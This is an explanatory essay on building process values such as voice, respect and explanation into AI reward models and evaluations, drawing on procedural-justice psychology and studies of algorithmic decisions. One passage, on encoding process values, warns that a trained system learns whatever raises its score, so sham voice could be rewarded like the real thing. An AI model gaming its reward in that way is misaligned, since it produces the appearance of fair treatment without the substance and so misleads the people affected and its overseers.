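# Encoding process values such as voice and dignity in reward models and evaluations

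## What process values are and why accuracy scores miss them

A process value is something that matters about how a person or institution makes and delivers a decision, apart from which decision it reaches. Examples are whether the people affected could state their case and whether anyone gave them reasons. Employers, public agencies and companies now use AI systems to help decide who gets a job, a benefit or a refund, and they mostly judge those systems by how often the decision is right. That leaves open whether AI systems could also be tested and trained on process values.

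Suppose two people apply for the same benefit. Both have savings above the legal limit, so the office refuses both, as the rules require. The first applicant gets a hearing, where she says that part of the money belongs to her sister. The official asks to see the account papers, then explains why the rules still count the money as the applicant's and how she can appeal. The second applicant gets a notice with the word "ineligible" on it.

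To score the office for accuracy, someone writes down the correct answer for each case (here, refuse) and awards a point if the office's answer matches. Both decisions earn the point, because what happened in the hearing and what the notice left out don't affect the score.

Accuracy scores pick up some failures of process indirectly. Hearings bring out facts, so an office that never holds them will probably get more cases wrong over a year, which would lower its average accuracy. But here the office was right both times, and the two applicants still had very different experiences.

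### Voice, respect and the kinds of justice

Both applicants are decision subjects, the people a decision is about, rather than observers, who only read or hear about it. Most of what only the first applicant got falls under procedural justice, the fairness of the process that leads to a decision. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divide procedural justice into fair decision-making and fair treatment.

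Fair decision-making consists of voice and neutrality. Voice is the chance to state one's case to the decision-maker and have them consider it. Neutrality means deciding on objective information and suitable criteria instead of personal prejudice, and applying the same rules across people and over time. Fair treatment consists of respect and trust. Respect covers politeness, dignity and regard for the person's rights. Trust is a judgement about the decision-maker's motives, which people base partly on whether the official honestly explains the decision and makes clear what happened to their arguments. *Procedural Justice*, a brief on policing, has the same four principles and calls the last one "conveying trustworthy motives".

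Voice belongs to both halves. Tyler and Mentovich list the opportunity to give input under decision-making, and whether authorities took that input into account under treatment. A system can easily provide the opportunity without considering the input. A web form with a comment box that nobody reads is sham voice, an invitation to speak that has no bearing on the decision.

Researchers who study workplaces divide the ground differently. Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013), in *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later*, pooled 493 independent samples and sorted them by four kinds of justice:

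- Distributive justice is the fairness of the outcome itself.
- Procedural justice is the fairness of the way the decision came about: whether it was consistent, accurate, unbiased and open to voice.
- Interpersonal justice is polite and respectful treatment while someone makes or announces the decision.
- Informational justice is honest and adequate explanation.

Many writers group the last two as interactional justice. The two benefit applicants were treated equally in terms of distributive justice, since they had the same excess savings, faced the same rule and got the same refusal. The hearing gave the first applicant voice, and the official's explanation gave her informational justice. The second applicant was not necessarily treated worse in every respect, because a neutral process can also end in a bare notice.

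Tyler and Mentovich count respect as part of procedural justice, while Colquitt and colleagues treat it as separate. Which definition is right matters little, but anyone comparing studies has to check which one each study uses, because a "procedural justice" score may or may not include politeness. People may also struggle to tell these dimensions of fairness apart. An earlier meta-analysis of 183 studies, *Justice at the millennium* (2001), found that the dimensions are moderately to highly related, but that each helps explain how fairly people think they were treated. That is a reason to score them separately, but because they overlap, a rater who liked an official's manner may also score the other dimensions higher.

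### Perceived and deserved legitimacy

Nearly all of these definitions concern perceptions. Tyler and Mentovich describe their field as the study of people's subjective evaluations of procedures. They also treat legitimacy as subjective, a quality that leads others to feel obliged to accept an authority's directives. This is perceived legitimacy, the belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and that one should accept the result.

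Whether the decision-maker deserves that acceptance is a separate matter. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025) opens by asking why people put up with others' power over them and whether they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive concept of legitimacy to the sociologist Max Weber, who considered a regime legitimate if its participants have a certain faith in it. The normative concept concerns whether the power meets some standard of justification.

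Perceived legitimacy and deserved legitimacy can differ in either direction. If the official had typed the refusal before the first applicant sat down, and would have sent it whatever she said, she might still go home satisfied. The second applicant might accept his notice only because he does not know that he can object. A third might leave a scrupulously fair hearing angry. Some theorists think the distinction is less sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites David Beetham's view that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which requires more than that they happen to believe in it. Even on that view, an applicant's satisfaction does not show that the process was legitimate. People's ratings are direct evidence of perceived legitimacy, but they are evidence of deserved legitimacy only so far as people can tell a real hearing from a staged one.

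### Evaluations and reward models

An evaluation of an AI system is a test with a set of inputs, a way of scoring what the system does with them, and usually a final number. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tests whether language models reach the answer that eligibility rules dictate. It uses 225 scenarios, some based on UK immigration requirements and others on invented rules for spacecraft certification and construction insurance. The paper comes from Aethis, a company that offers a rule-based alternative, so its comparisons call for some caution, but it is a clear example of such a test.

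The benchmark measures something important. In its first round, in March 2026, every error went against the person, with models turning away eligible applicants and denying valid claims. But leading models scored 100% on the 43 scenarios about English-language requirements, and a system could match that score while telling unsuccessful applicants nothing.

Developers already test for fairness as well as accuracy, but two common fairness measures also miss how people are treated. Demographic parity checks whether different groups get favourable decisions at the same rate, and equalized odds checks whether the system makes errors at the same rate for each group. An auditor computes them from the decisions, each person's group and, for equalized odds, the correct answers, so the same decision is recorded identically whether the person got a hearing or a one-word notice. *Bridging Formal and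 Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that a system can satisfy such measures and still strike people as unjust, and that the measures are most likely to fall short on respectful treatment, adequate explanation and the right to contest. The paper presents a framework in progress and has no data of its own.

Developers use evaluations to grade a system and reward models to help train it. To build a reward model, they ask a person or another AI model which of two outputs for the same input is better. The two outputs and the verdict form a preference pair. The developers collect many pairs and train the reward model to give the preferred output the higher score as often as possible. The reward model can then score new outputs, and the developers use those scores to train a second model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Some reward models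 are built for one kind of task, while general ones, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) covers, learn preferences across many.

What a reward model learns about treatment therefore depends on how the responses in each pair differ. If a rater prefers a letter that correctly refuses a benefit to one that grants it by mistake, the model learns about benefit rules. If both letters correctly refuse but only one gives reasons, the model learns whether the rater values reasons. Real pairs tend to differ in several ways at once, so the model learns a mix of correctness, tone, length and explanation in proportions that nobody chose.

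### Process supervision is something else

In AI training, "process" already has a settled meaning that differs from its meaning in "process values." Process supervision rewards a model for correct reasoning steps. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, while a process reward adds up scores for the intermediate steps. The method developed around mathematics, where checking only the final answer of a long solution doesn't show where it went wrong. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls such a check a coarse signal for long chains of thought and presents reward models that score each step as the remedy.

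Process supervision is far from measuring dignity or voice, as one common way of scoring a step shows. A second model takes the solution up to that step and finishes it many times. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* explains that the step's score is the fraction of those attempts that reach the known correct answer. A good step is therefore one that tends to lead to the right result. At the benefit office, process supervision would reward a system for adding up the savings accounts properly before comparing the total with the limit. The reasoning behind the second applicant's notice could be flawless in this sense, and might even contain an honest explanation, but somebody would still have to give him that explanation.

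"Procedural fairness" also has a technical sense that overlaps with the psychological one. It means that a model applies consistent, non-discriminatory criteria to everyone. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that two models can produce identical distributions of predictions while applying entirely different criteria to different demographic groups, which an audit of outcomes would not reveal. This sense of fairness is close to neutrality but leaves out voice and respect, so a model could meet the standard while ignoring everyone's objections.

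### What evaluators of justice tools have measured

Courts and tribunals are a good place to check how large the gap is in practice, since one would expect fair process to be measured there if anywhere. Holli Sargeant (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI in UK administrative, civil and family justice up to mid-2026 in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, written for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds social research. She mapped 45 tools in use or in development, and only seven had a publicly available evaluation. Of the 27 tools already live, 22 had none. Government bodies carried out three of the seven evaluations, on government tools, and a vendor commissioned another.

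The research literature has the same emphasis. Of the 48 UK studies Sargeant found, 31 focused mainly on efficiency and effectiveness. Six focused mainly on the experiences and outcomes of people with legal problems, and 26 did not address that subject at all.

Sargeant calls her first finding a measurement gap. She found no study of how AI-assisted processes in UK justice settings affected the people whose cases went through them, whether the tool sorted, advised on or helped decide the case. Evaluators asked the staff who operate the tools, relied on their own estimates of time saved, and tested narrow tasks under controlled conditions.

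The Home Office's evaluation of two asylum tools reported on accuracy but not on how asylum seekers experienced the process. One tool summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, and the other searches information about asylum seekers' countries of origin. Neither may make a decision. Home Office researchers compared decision-makers who had the tools with others who did not, and found inaccurate outputs in about 9% of cases. The pilot had too few cases to check whether the errors fell more heavily on some groups. A randomised trial tested Caddy, an assistant that drafts answers for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice, but the findings published so far cover the advisers and not the people who came for help.

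The other finding relevant to process values is a legitimacy gap. Evaluators focus on performance, while users, according to Sargeant, mainly experience AI in terms of procedural fairness, dignity, transparency, human engagement and whether someone exercised independent judgement. The evidence for this gap is weaker than for the measurement gap, for the related reason that hardly anyone has studied people in real cases. It comes largely from experiments with hypothetical scenarios, including some on UK tribunals. Sargeant grants that such experiments cannot replace evidence of what people go through.

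Sargeant also argues that speed can be part of fair treatment. For someone stuck in a long backlog, or who would otherwise get no help, prompt and available support is part of the experience of justice. The benefit case looks different if the first applicant waited eight months for her hearing and the second had his answer the next morning. In the policy brief that accompanies the review, Sargeant adds that some international evidence suggests groups who distrust the existing system may see AI as a chance of fairer treatment. She frames the question as whether institutions have struck the right balance between procedural protection and accessible resolution, and nobody yet has the measurements to answer it.

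Encoding a process value in an AI system involves four tasks. The first is to specify the value, which means turning "she had a proper hearing" into criteria definite enough that two people reading the same file would mostly agree. The second is to elicit judgements about it, which requires deciding whether to ask decision subjects or observers. The third is to measure it across more cases than people can read. In practice this means automatic scoring, even though part of what matters, such as whether anyone considered what she said, may leave no trace in the text. The fourth, if the score is to shape the system, is to reward the system for scoring well. The system then learns whatever raises the score, and a hearing that changes nothing might raise it as much as a real one.

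## Why being heard and respected matters to people: the psychological evidence

People who lose a case, a job or a benefit usually accept the outcome more readily when they think the process was fair. Psychologists have studied this "fair process effect" since the 1970s and still disagree about why it happens. The reason matters when building process values into an AI system. If applicants want a hearing only because it improves their chances, a system that already decides correctly could drop it with little loss to anyone. Greater accuracy would not make up for the missing hearing if they want it for some other reason.

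### Control over the process

The research began with laboratory experiments on legal procedure, which John Thibaut, a social psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, ran and published in 1975 as *Procedural Justice: A Psychological Analysis*. They distinguished two kinds of control that disputants can have, as Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* explains. Decision control is the degree to which disputants can dictate the outcome. Process control is control over developing and selecting the information used to make the decision.

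*Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) explains how procedures differ in who holds process control and decision control. People who bargain with each other keep both. In mediation, they keep decision control but let a third party run some of the process. In an adversarial trial, as in England or the United States, they give up decision control but keep process control, because their own lawyers choose and present the evidence. In a purely inquisitorial procedure, the judge controls both. The applicant at the benefit office never had decision control, but her hearing gave her some process control because she could bring up her sister's money.

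In the best known of the experiments, participants faced a charge of business espionage. Some had reason to believe they were guilty, some that they were innocent, and some didn't know. The experimenters tried them under an adversarial or an inquisitorial procedure, announced a verdict of guilty or not guilty, and asked how fair the process had been. Unsurprisingly, a favorable verdict raised the fairness ratings, but the adversarial procedure also raised them regardless of the verdict. Menke (1990), in *Voice Content*, calls this the more striking result, because the dominant theory at the time held that people judge fairness by what they get relative to what they put in. In another of the book's studies, people preferred the adversarial procedure even before they knew which side of the case they would be on.

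Thibaut and Walker explained this instrumentally. On their view, people value voice because it gets them better outcomes. A person who can't make the decision can still try to influence it, and process control is the next best thing to making the decision.

Some of their own results fit the explanation poorly. Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 review of the book describes an experiment in which the judge was either very active or very passive. The experimenters expected an active judge to make participants feel less in control, but the judge's manner had no effect on how just the trial seemed. Another experiment tested which parts of the adversarial procedure people liked. Participants became more satisfied with each addition: a second lawyer, a lawyer on the client's side, and a lawyer whom the client had chosen. Observers cared only about the second lawyer. This was early evidence that the people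 in a case notice things about a procedure that onlookers don't.

Plainly better accuracy does not explain people's preference for the adversarial procedure either. Sevier describes an experiment from the same research group in which participants gathered facts for the court. Participants acting as advocates passed on almost none of the facts that hurt their client, while neutral investigators passed on good and bad facts in nearly equal proportion. The adversarial procedure did have one advantage, which appeared when decision-makers had first read a series of similar cases, most of them unlawful. Those earlier cases influenced their verdict less when two opposing presenters gave the evidence.

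Diamond and Zeisel's main complaint was that the experiments compared caricatures. Real continental courts have lawyers for both sides, who can ask questions once the judge has finished, whereas the inquisitorial judge in the laboratory sometimes learned about the case only by questioning the parties. They also doubted that college students could stand in for the public. Later evidence is reassuring on the second point. *How Litigants Evaluate the Characteristics of Legal Procedures* reports a survey of 413 people with civil cases in California, Oregon and Utah. Like the students, they preferred a third party to be in control. They liked best a procedure in which a lawyer spoke for them, so for many of them having a voice meant having a competent representative. They least liked talking freely with the other side.

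### Voice before and after the decision

In 1977, the psychologist Robert Folger studied the question outside the courtroom. His participants worked for a manager who divided up the pay, and only some of them could tell the manager what division they thought fair. Folger called this opportunity "voice", a word he took from the economist Albert Hirschman, who had used it for customers who complain instead of taking their business elsewhere. Researchers have since used the term "voice effect" for the general finding that people judge a procedure fairer when they can state their opinion than when they can't.

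By itself, the voice effect fits Thibaut and Walker's explanation. People who want a good outcome should want to give their opinion before a decision is made, because it might change the decision. To find out whether people want anything beyond influence, an experimenter has to let them give their opinion when it can't affect the decision.

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether having a say affects how fair people think a procedure is. Students worked on a task towards a target that an experimenter set. One group gave their views before the experimenter decided on the target, a second gave theirs only after hearing the final target, and a third was never asked. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards, then those who never spoke.

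Students who spoke only after the decision still rated the procedure higher than those who stayed silent, which they should not have done if voice were only a means to a better outcome. The timing of their input also mattered, which suggests that influence is relevant too. The students' sense of control over the target explained part of the benefit of speaking, but not all of it.

The instrumental account seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the students' reports of how much control they felt accounted for only part of it. Its defenders could reply that students who spoke after the target was set may have doubted that it was final, or hoped to soften the experimenter's next decision. No laboratory experiment can rule out every such hope.

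The late speakers had no more say over the target than the silent group, yet they thought the procedure was fairer. A fairness rating can therefore rise without anyone gaining influence. But people who realize that their voice was a sham can end up angrier than if they had been given no chance to speak.

In a simulated performance appraisal with 104 students, Menke separately varied whether the students could expect their comments to affect the result and how fairly the person in charge treated them. Both influence and fairer treatment raised the students' ratings of the procedure.

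If job applicants value an appeal because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when the employer's system makes more mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of AI hiring systems and asked which they would rather have judge them. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and some let rejected applicants ask for a human to review the decision. The researchers randomised each feature independently, so they could see whether the value of the appeal changed with the error rate.

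An appeal raised a system's chance of being picked by about 16 percentage points on average, and this effect barely changed as errors became more common. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a change of less than five points as negligible, and the result met both that threshold and a stricter one of three points. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that applicants see an appeal only as a way to fix errors.

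This result doesn't rule out the instrumental account, though. The job seekers knew that they could appeal but not how often appeals succeeded. Some may have assumed that a company with a sloppy system would also handle appeals sloppily, which would offset the greater need for appeals. They were also choosing between descriptions on a screen, with no job at stake.

### What treatment tells people about their standing

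In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), Lind and Tom Tyler, another psychologist, proposed an explanation for why voice might matter even when it can't change the decision. They extended it in *A Relational Model of Authority in Groups* (1992). Their account starts from a dilemma. People benefit greatly from belonging to groups, from families and firms to whole countries, but belonging means letting others make some decisions for them, and those others might neglect, exploit or exclude them. People can't easily tell from a single decision whether this is happening, because even a well-meaning authority sometimes has to say no.

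So people look at how the authority treats them. According to Lind and Tyler, they attend to three things: whether the procedure is neutral, whether the decision-maker can be trusted, and what their treatment indicates about their standing in the group. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal had already included versions of neutrality and trustworthiness in his rules for fair procedure, and MacCoun regards standing as the distinctive addition. People judge whether they are full members of the group by whether they are treated respectfully or rudely.

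This accounts for the responses of students who spoke after the target was set. An experimenter who asks for a student's opinion shows the student that it is considered worth hearing, whether or not the target can still change. The same idea would also explain why a curt official can spoil a favourable decision.

The relational account, unlike the instrumental one, predicts that treatment should matter more to people who care about the group, because it signals their standing in it. MacCoun cites several studies that support this prediction. Process has stronger effects on people who identify strongly with the group, and usually also when the authority is a member of it. It has weaker effects on people who identify strongly with a minority and only weakly with the wider society. This last finding should concern public agencies, because the people who trust them least may also be the hardest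 to win over through respectful treatment.

Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and colleagues (2006) found in *How do people react to negative procedures?* that participants reacted worst when the experimenter refused to hear their opinion but heard someone else's, and both the experimenter and that other person belonged to a different group from their own. In that situation the refusal looks like bias. Participants reacted less negatively to being denied a say when the refusal had a more innocent explanation.

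A third possibility is that people may think it is wrong to decide about somebody without hearing them. Cropanzano and colleagues (2001) call this the moral virtues model and list it alongside the instrumental and relational models. Even young children seem to have the intuition. MacCoun cites a study in which American first graders disapproved of a mother who punished her child over a broken vase without first asking a witness. The children were judging a story, so their own outcomes and status were not at stake. None of the experiments on late voice can distinguish a concern for standing from this moral conviction.

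Tyler also concluded that people who feel fairly treated by a legal authority come to see it as legitimate, and that people who see it as legitimate accept its decisions and obey the law. His main evidence in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) came from interviews with Chicago residents about the police, the courts and their own conduct. He interviewed many of them again later. Views about fairness in the first round predicted law-abiding behaviour in the second significantly better than first-round behaviour predicted later views about fairness. We would expect this pattern if perceived fairness leads to compliance, although the residents were reporting on their own behaviour.

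### Process counts most when the outcome is bad

Process and outcome each affect how people feel, and they also interact. Fair process makes a large difference to people who get a bad outcome and a smaller difference to people who get a good one. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) repeatedly found this pattern in results from 45 independent samples, including litigants, laid-off workers, smokers whose employer had just banned smoking, and 106 authors who had received either a rejection or an invitation to revise from a psychology journal.

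The numbers below are invented to illustrate that pattern. They show how willing applicants might be to accept a decision, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Decision | Poor process | Fair process | Gain from fair process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Granted | 5.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

Read downwards, the table also shows that the decision itself shifts acceptance by 3.5 points when the process is poor, but by only 1.5 when it is fair. A fair process therefore reduces the effect of a refusal. Acceptance is much lower when a poor process ends in a refusal than in any of the other three cases.

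Behaviour can follow the same pattern. Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe a 1993 laboratory experiment in which the management researcher Jerald Greenberg paid participants fairly or unfairly for clerical work. He also varied how sound the basis for their pay was and how considerately he treated them, then gave them a chance to take money they weren't owed. They stole the most when unfair pay came with unfair treatment.

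A bad outcome may make people care about process for several reasons. In the explanation Folger developed, people compare their result with a better one they can easily imagine. The second applicant at the benefit office, who got a one-word notice, can tell himself that a proper hearing would have gone his way. The first applicant had a proper hearing and still lost, so it is harder for her to think that. Another explanation is long-term self-interest. Procedures tend to last, so someone who loses under a fair one can expect to do better next time, while someone who loses under an arbitrary one can't. The relational account can also explain the pattern. People look for reasons when something goes wrong, so after a refusal they look for signs of how the authority regards them.

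The review's count of 45 shows that the interaction is common, but the review doesn't establish how strong it is or how often it fails to appear. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not calculate an average effect size, because the studies measured such different things. They also acknowledge studies that found no interaction. One of these is *Procedure and outcome effects on reactions to adjudicated resolution of conflicts*, a 1980 experiment in which 111 students stood trial for something they knew they hadn't done, and procedure and verdict mostly had separate effects.

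The fair process effect can also reverse when researchers ask people how they feel about themselves, so that a bad outcome hurts more after a fair process than after an unfair one. Students who got a poor exam mark under fair grading, for example, had nobody else to blame. Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023), in *Experimental insight into the fair process effect and its boundary conditions*, found a related pattern when they asked participants in the Netherlands to imagine being a defendant in a criminal court. A fair hearing raised trust in judges among participants who attributed little of the outcome to external causes. Among those who attributed more of it to external causes, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant.

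Strong moral convictions also limit the effect of fair procedures. MacCoun describes experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka in which participants read about a trial. Due process affected what they thought of the verdict when the case was ambiguous, but participants who had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent thought a conviction unfair however well the court had behaved. Similarly, courtesy probably won't make up for wrongly refusing someone a benefit, at least if the applicant can see that the refusal is a mistake.

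Because of this interaction, an average across all applicants can understate how much process matters to those who were refused. Suppose an agency grants 90% of applications and the invented figures above are right. Moving everyone from a poor process to a fair one raises acceptance by 2.5 points among those refused, but by only 0.7 points on average, because most people got what they wanted and hardly cared about the process. An agency that surveys everyone and reports only the average will conclude that process matters little.

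### Does fair treatment cause acceptance?

The laboratory experiments show that changing a procedure can change how people judge it. Most of the evidence from real life is weaker because it comes from surveys that ask people how fairly an authority treated them and whether they accept its decision. The two answers are correlated, possibly because fair treatment leads to acceptance. But people who already respect the police may be more likely both to remember an officer as polite and to accept the officer's decision, and people in a good mood may give every question a high rating.

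The political scientist James Gibson made the first objection in 1989, arguing that Tyler had cause and effect reversed and that people see a procedure as fair because they already think the institution legitimate. In national survey data, Gibson found correlations of 0.42 between fairness and legitimacy, 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance, and 0.05 (not statistically significant) between fairness and acceptance.

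Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski replied that their theory predicted Gibson's figures. If fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy, the link between fairness and acceptance should be roughly the product of the two steps, and 0.42 times 0.15 is about 0.06. Gibson's figures are therefore consistent with Tyler's theory, but they aren't evidence for it. Correlations like these can't show which of two things came first. MacCoun thinks causation almost certainly runs both ways.

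Studying people's behavior addresses some of the limits of relying on what they say. MacCoun describes how New Jersey introduced quick, informal arbitration hearings in the 1980s to clear a backlog of car accident cases. Officials expected the hearings to replace trials, but they mostly replaced private settlements, which fell from 92% of cases to 45%. Litigants most often said they chose a hearing over a settlement so they could tell their side of the story. In a later study of federal arbitration in nine states, litigants' decisions to accept an award rather than go to trial were more closely related to how fair they thought the hearing was than to the size of the award.

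Greenberg (1990) also studied theft outside the laboratory, comparing employee theft during a temporary pay cut with theft before and after it. Theft rose during the cut, and rose more where management had explained it badly. The evidence from doctors is more mixed. Researchers analysed recordings of office visits and found that primary care doctors with no malpractice claims spent more time with patients, explained more and asked for patients' opinions more often than those who had faced claims. The researchers found no such difference among surgeons.

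Fair treatment can also predict people's self-reported attitudes better than their behaviour. In a California survey by Tyler and Yuen Huo, trust in the authority's motives (with a coefficient of 0.46) and fair treatment (0.32) predicted whether people accepted the outcome of an encounter better than the fairness of the outcome did (0.09). A coefficient of 0 would mean no association. For a direct measure of compliance, the corresponding figures were 0.12, 0.06 and 0.07. Tyler and Huo explain this difference by arguing that people also comply out of fear. Their explanation is reasonable, but an institution that mainly wants compliance should expect less from fair treatment than the figures for acceptance suggest.

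The most direct way to test causation is to train some officials to treat people more fairly, choose at random where they work, and measure what changes. Policing researchers have done this several times, with mixed results. In *Procedural Justice, Routine Encounters and Citizen Perceptions of Police*, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues (2012) randomised roadside breath-testing operations in Queensland, Australia. At half of them, officers followed a short script that explained the test, invited questions and thanked the driver. Among drivers who returned a survey, those who heard the script viewed the encounter and the police more favourably, but most drivers in both groups did not return it.

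Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tested a similar approach in Scotland and reported in 2015 that it did not improve general trust in the police. Drivers were, if anything, less satisfied where officers used it. The researchers later attributed much of this to how the police force introduced the trial, which left some officers feeling unfairly treated themselves. Scottish officers may also have already been courteous enough that a script could add little.

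*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd et al., 2022) describes a larger trial at 120 crime hot spots in three American cities. Officers given intensive training in procedural justice treated people more respectfully, according to observers who rode along, and made fewer arrests. Crime fell by 14% relative to the comparison areas. Residents were less likely to say that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force, but their ratings of procedural justice and legitimacy did not detectably change.

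These trials do not contradict the laboratory results, because they test something harder. In a laboratory experiment, researchers compare having a say with having none, and ask participants about it minutes later. A traffic stop is one brief event in a lifetime of dealing with or hearing about the police, and most people who live near a hot spot never meet the trained officers. The American trial is especially relevant to anyone planning to score treatment, because observers saw officers' conduct improve while the public's ratings of fairness did not change. The cities would have judged the training a success or a failure depending on which measure they used.

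### Culture and deference to authority

Thibaut and Walker's team worried early on that Americans might like adversarial trials because they grew up with them. When the team asked students in the United States, England, France and Germany to choose between procedures, all four groups preferred the adversarial one, including the French and Germans, whose own courts are not adversarial. Later results are less uniform. Sevier cites a 2003 study in which Dutch participants preferred the inquisitorial system and thought it fairer, while Americans favored the adversarial system on both counts. MacCoun notes that people in Asian countries tend to divide their support between adversarial procedures and mediation. One explanation is that open confrontation is less welcome where people value social harmony more.

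Concern for fair process seems to vary less across cultures than preference for a particular kind of trial. Brockner and Wiesenfeld found the interaction between process and outcome in one German, two Hong Kong and four Dutch samples as well as in American ones. Seven samples from three prosperous places can't show that the effect is universal, but they are evidence that it isn't only American.

How much voice people expect varies between societies. *Culture and Procedural Justice* (Brockner et al., 2001) compared societies by power distance, the degree to which people accept that some have more power than others. Having little voice lowered people's commitment to their organisation more in the United States and Germany, where power distance is low, than in China, Mexico and Hong Kong, where it is higher.

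People who think decisions belong to those in charge may really value voice less, in which case a standard built on American ratings would impose a foreign preference on them. Or they may have learned not to expect a hearing, and so don't rate an authority lower for refusing one. Both would produce the same low survey ratings, so an agency that serves people of many backgrounds can't take a lack of complaints about voice as proof that nobody wanted to be heard.

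## How people judge decisions made by machines

Nearly all the psychological evidence on fair process concerns human authorities. Some of the reasons people care about process should apply to machines too. For example, someone who wants a hearing because it might change the result should want one from any decision-maker that takes her words into account. The relational account, in which people value a hearing as a sign of their standing in a shared group, is harder to extend to machines because a computer program doesn't belong to any group.

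Most researchers have studied the question with vignettes, short written stories about a decision. They give people versions of the same story that differ in one detail, such as whether a judge or an algorithm decides, and compare the average ratings. They assign the versions at random, so with large groups a clear difference in the averages can be attributed to the changed detail.

### Early experiments

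*Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (Min Kyung Lee, 2018) was one of the first studies to compare how people judge decisions made by humans and by algorithms. Participants read about a decision at work made by either a manager or an algorithm. They found the algorithm about as fair as the manager when the decision seemed to need only mechanical skill, as in assigning tasks and drawing up shifts. When it seemed to need human judgement, as in hiring and evaluating performance, they found the algorithm less fair and trusted it less, often because they thought it lacked intuition.

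Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, used stories in which an algorithm always decided against the person: a refused loan, a missed promotion, a higher insurance premium, a frozen bank account or a lost seat on an overbooked flight. They did not compare these with decisions made by people. They first asked 19 people in a small British city to think aloud about such cases. The paper's title quotes one participant's objection to a decision based on statistics about other people. Another complained that there was "no sense of negotiation", and a third called the system rude. But some readily accepted a refusal when the explanation showed what the applicant could have done differently, such as asking for a smaller loan.

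The researchers then tested four kinds of explanation online with 325 people. One listed how much each factor had counted, and another showed how much each would have had to change to alter the result. A third described a similar past customer, and the last gave statistics for people of the same age, gender or income. A comparison group got no explanation. Among people who saw only one kind, any effect of the explanation was masked by the much larger effect of which story they read. The kind of explanation mattered mainly to a separate group of 65, who could compare all four on the same case. Real applicants usually get only one explanation, so they can't make that comparison.

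Binns and colleagues planned to use standard questions from workplace research, including one on whether people could express their views and feelings. In early testing, participants found such questions hard to interpret, partly because the cases were hypothetical and partly because the questions seemed to be about dealings between humans. The researchers dropped these questions, so their study includes many remarks about indignity but no ratings of indignity or voice.

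Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair*, asked why an algorithm might seem unfair even if it removes human bias. They ran four laboratory experiments with 798 participants and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. Participants rated personnel decisions as less fair when an algorithm made them, because they thought the algorithm reduced people to what a computer can count and ignored context. They therefore assumed it had used less accurate information than a person who made the same decision.

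This evidence suggests that people who complain about being reduced to a number are partly complaining that the algorithm gets the facts wrong. Chun and colleagues (2024) put more weight on dignity in *What Algorithmic Evaluation Fails to Deliver*, where they describe a lack of respectful treatment and individual consideration. An algorithm that also read an employee's account of a bad quarter would have better facts, but that might not help an employee who finds it degrading to be judged by a machine, however good its data.

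Yurrita and colleagues (2023) tested whether three measures make algorithmic decisions seem fairer in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a study in which 267 participants judged a story about a loan application. Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness, and a chance to contest the decision raised ratings of procedural fairness. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either.

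### A hearing before an algorithm

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested whether people value a hearing when a machine conducts it. In September 2020, they gave 1,710 Americans, sampled to match the national population, one of three stories about a man called John Smith. In the stories, he unsuccessfully seeks a refund for a camera with a smudged lens, bail after the police find marijuana in his car, or a light sentence for manslaughter.

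The researchers also independently varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. When the hearing was before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. When people could follow the reasoning, it was presented as a flowchart from which John could work out how much each factor had counted.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Ratings were 0.47 points lower on average when an algorithm decided. A hearing raised them by 0.30 points and understandable reasoning by 0.31. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people and got similar results. Ratings were 0.58 points lower when an algorithm decided, and rose by 0.29 with a hearing and 0.30 with understandable reasoning.

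In the larger study, a hearing before the algorithm helped about as much as a hearing before a judge, although on a strict reading of the relational account it should have helped less. One possible reason is that people apply social rules to computers even when they know better. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people rated a computer more favorably when that same computer asked for the rating. The stories also described the hearing as a way for the algorithm to assess John's credibility and emotions, so participants may have valued it as a source of evidence. Or they may have credited the court for choosing to offer John a hearing, whether a judge or the algorithm conducted it. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

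In the bail study, the gains from a hearing and from understandable reasoning add up to 0.58 points, the same as the loss from using an algorithm. An algorithm with both scored about as well as a human judge with neither, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". Offsetting closes the gap only where the human process is worse in other ways. Participants preferred the human by about 0.65 points when both processes included a hearing and by 0.52 when neither did, though the difference between those two gaps is small enough to be chance. Offsetting could therefore help a benefit office that now decides on paper without hearings, but an office that already holds good hearings would lose something by handing them to a machine.

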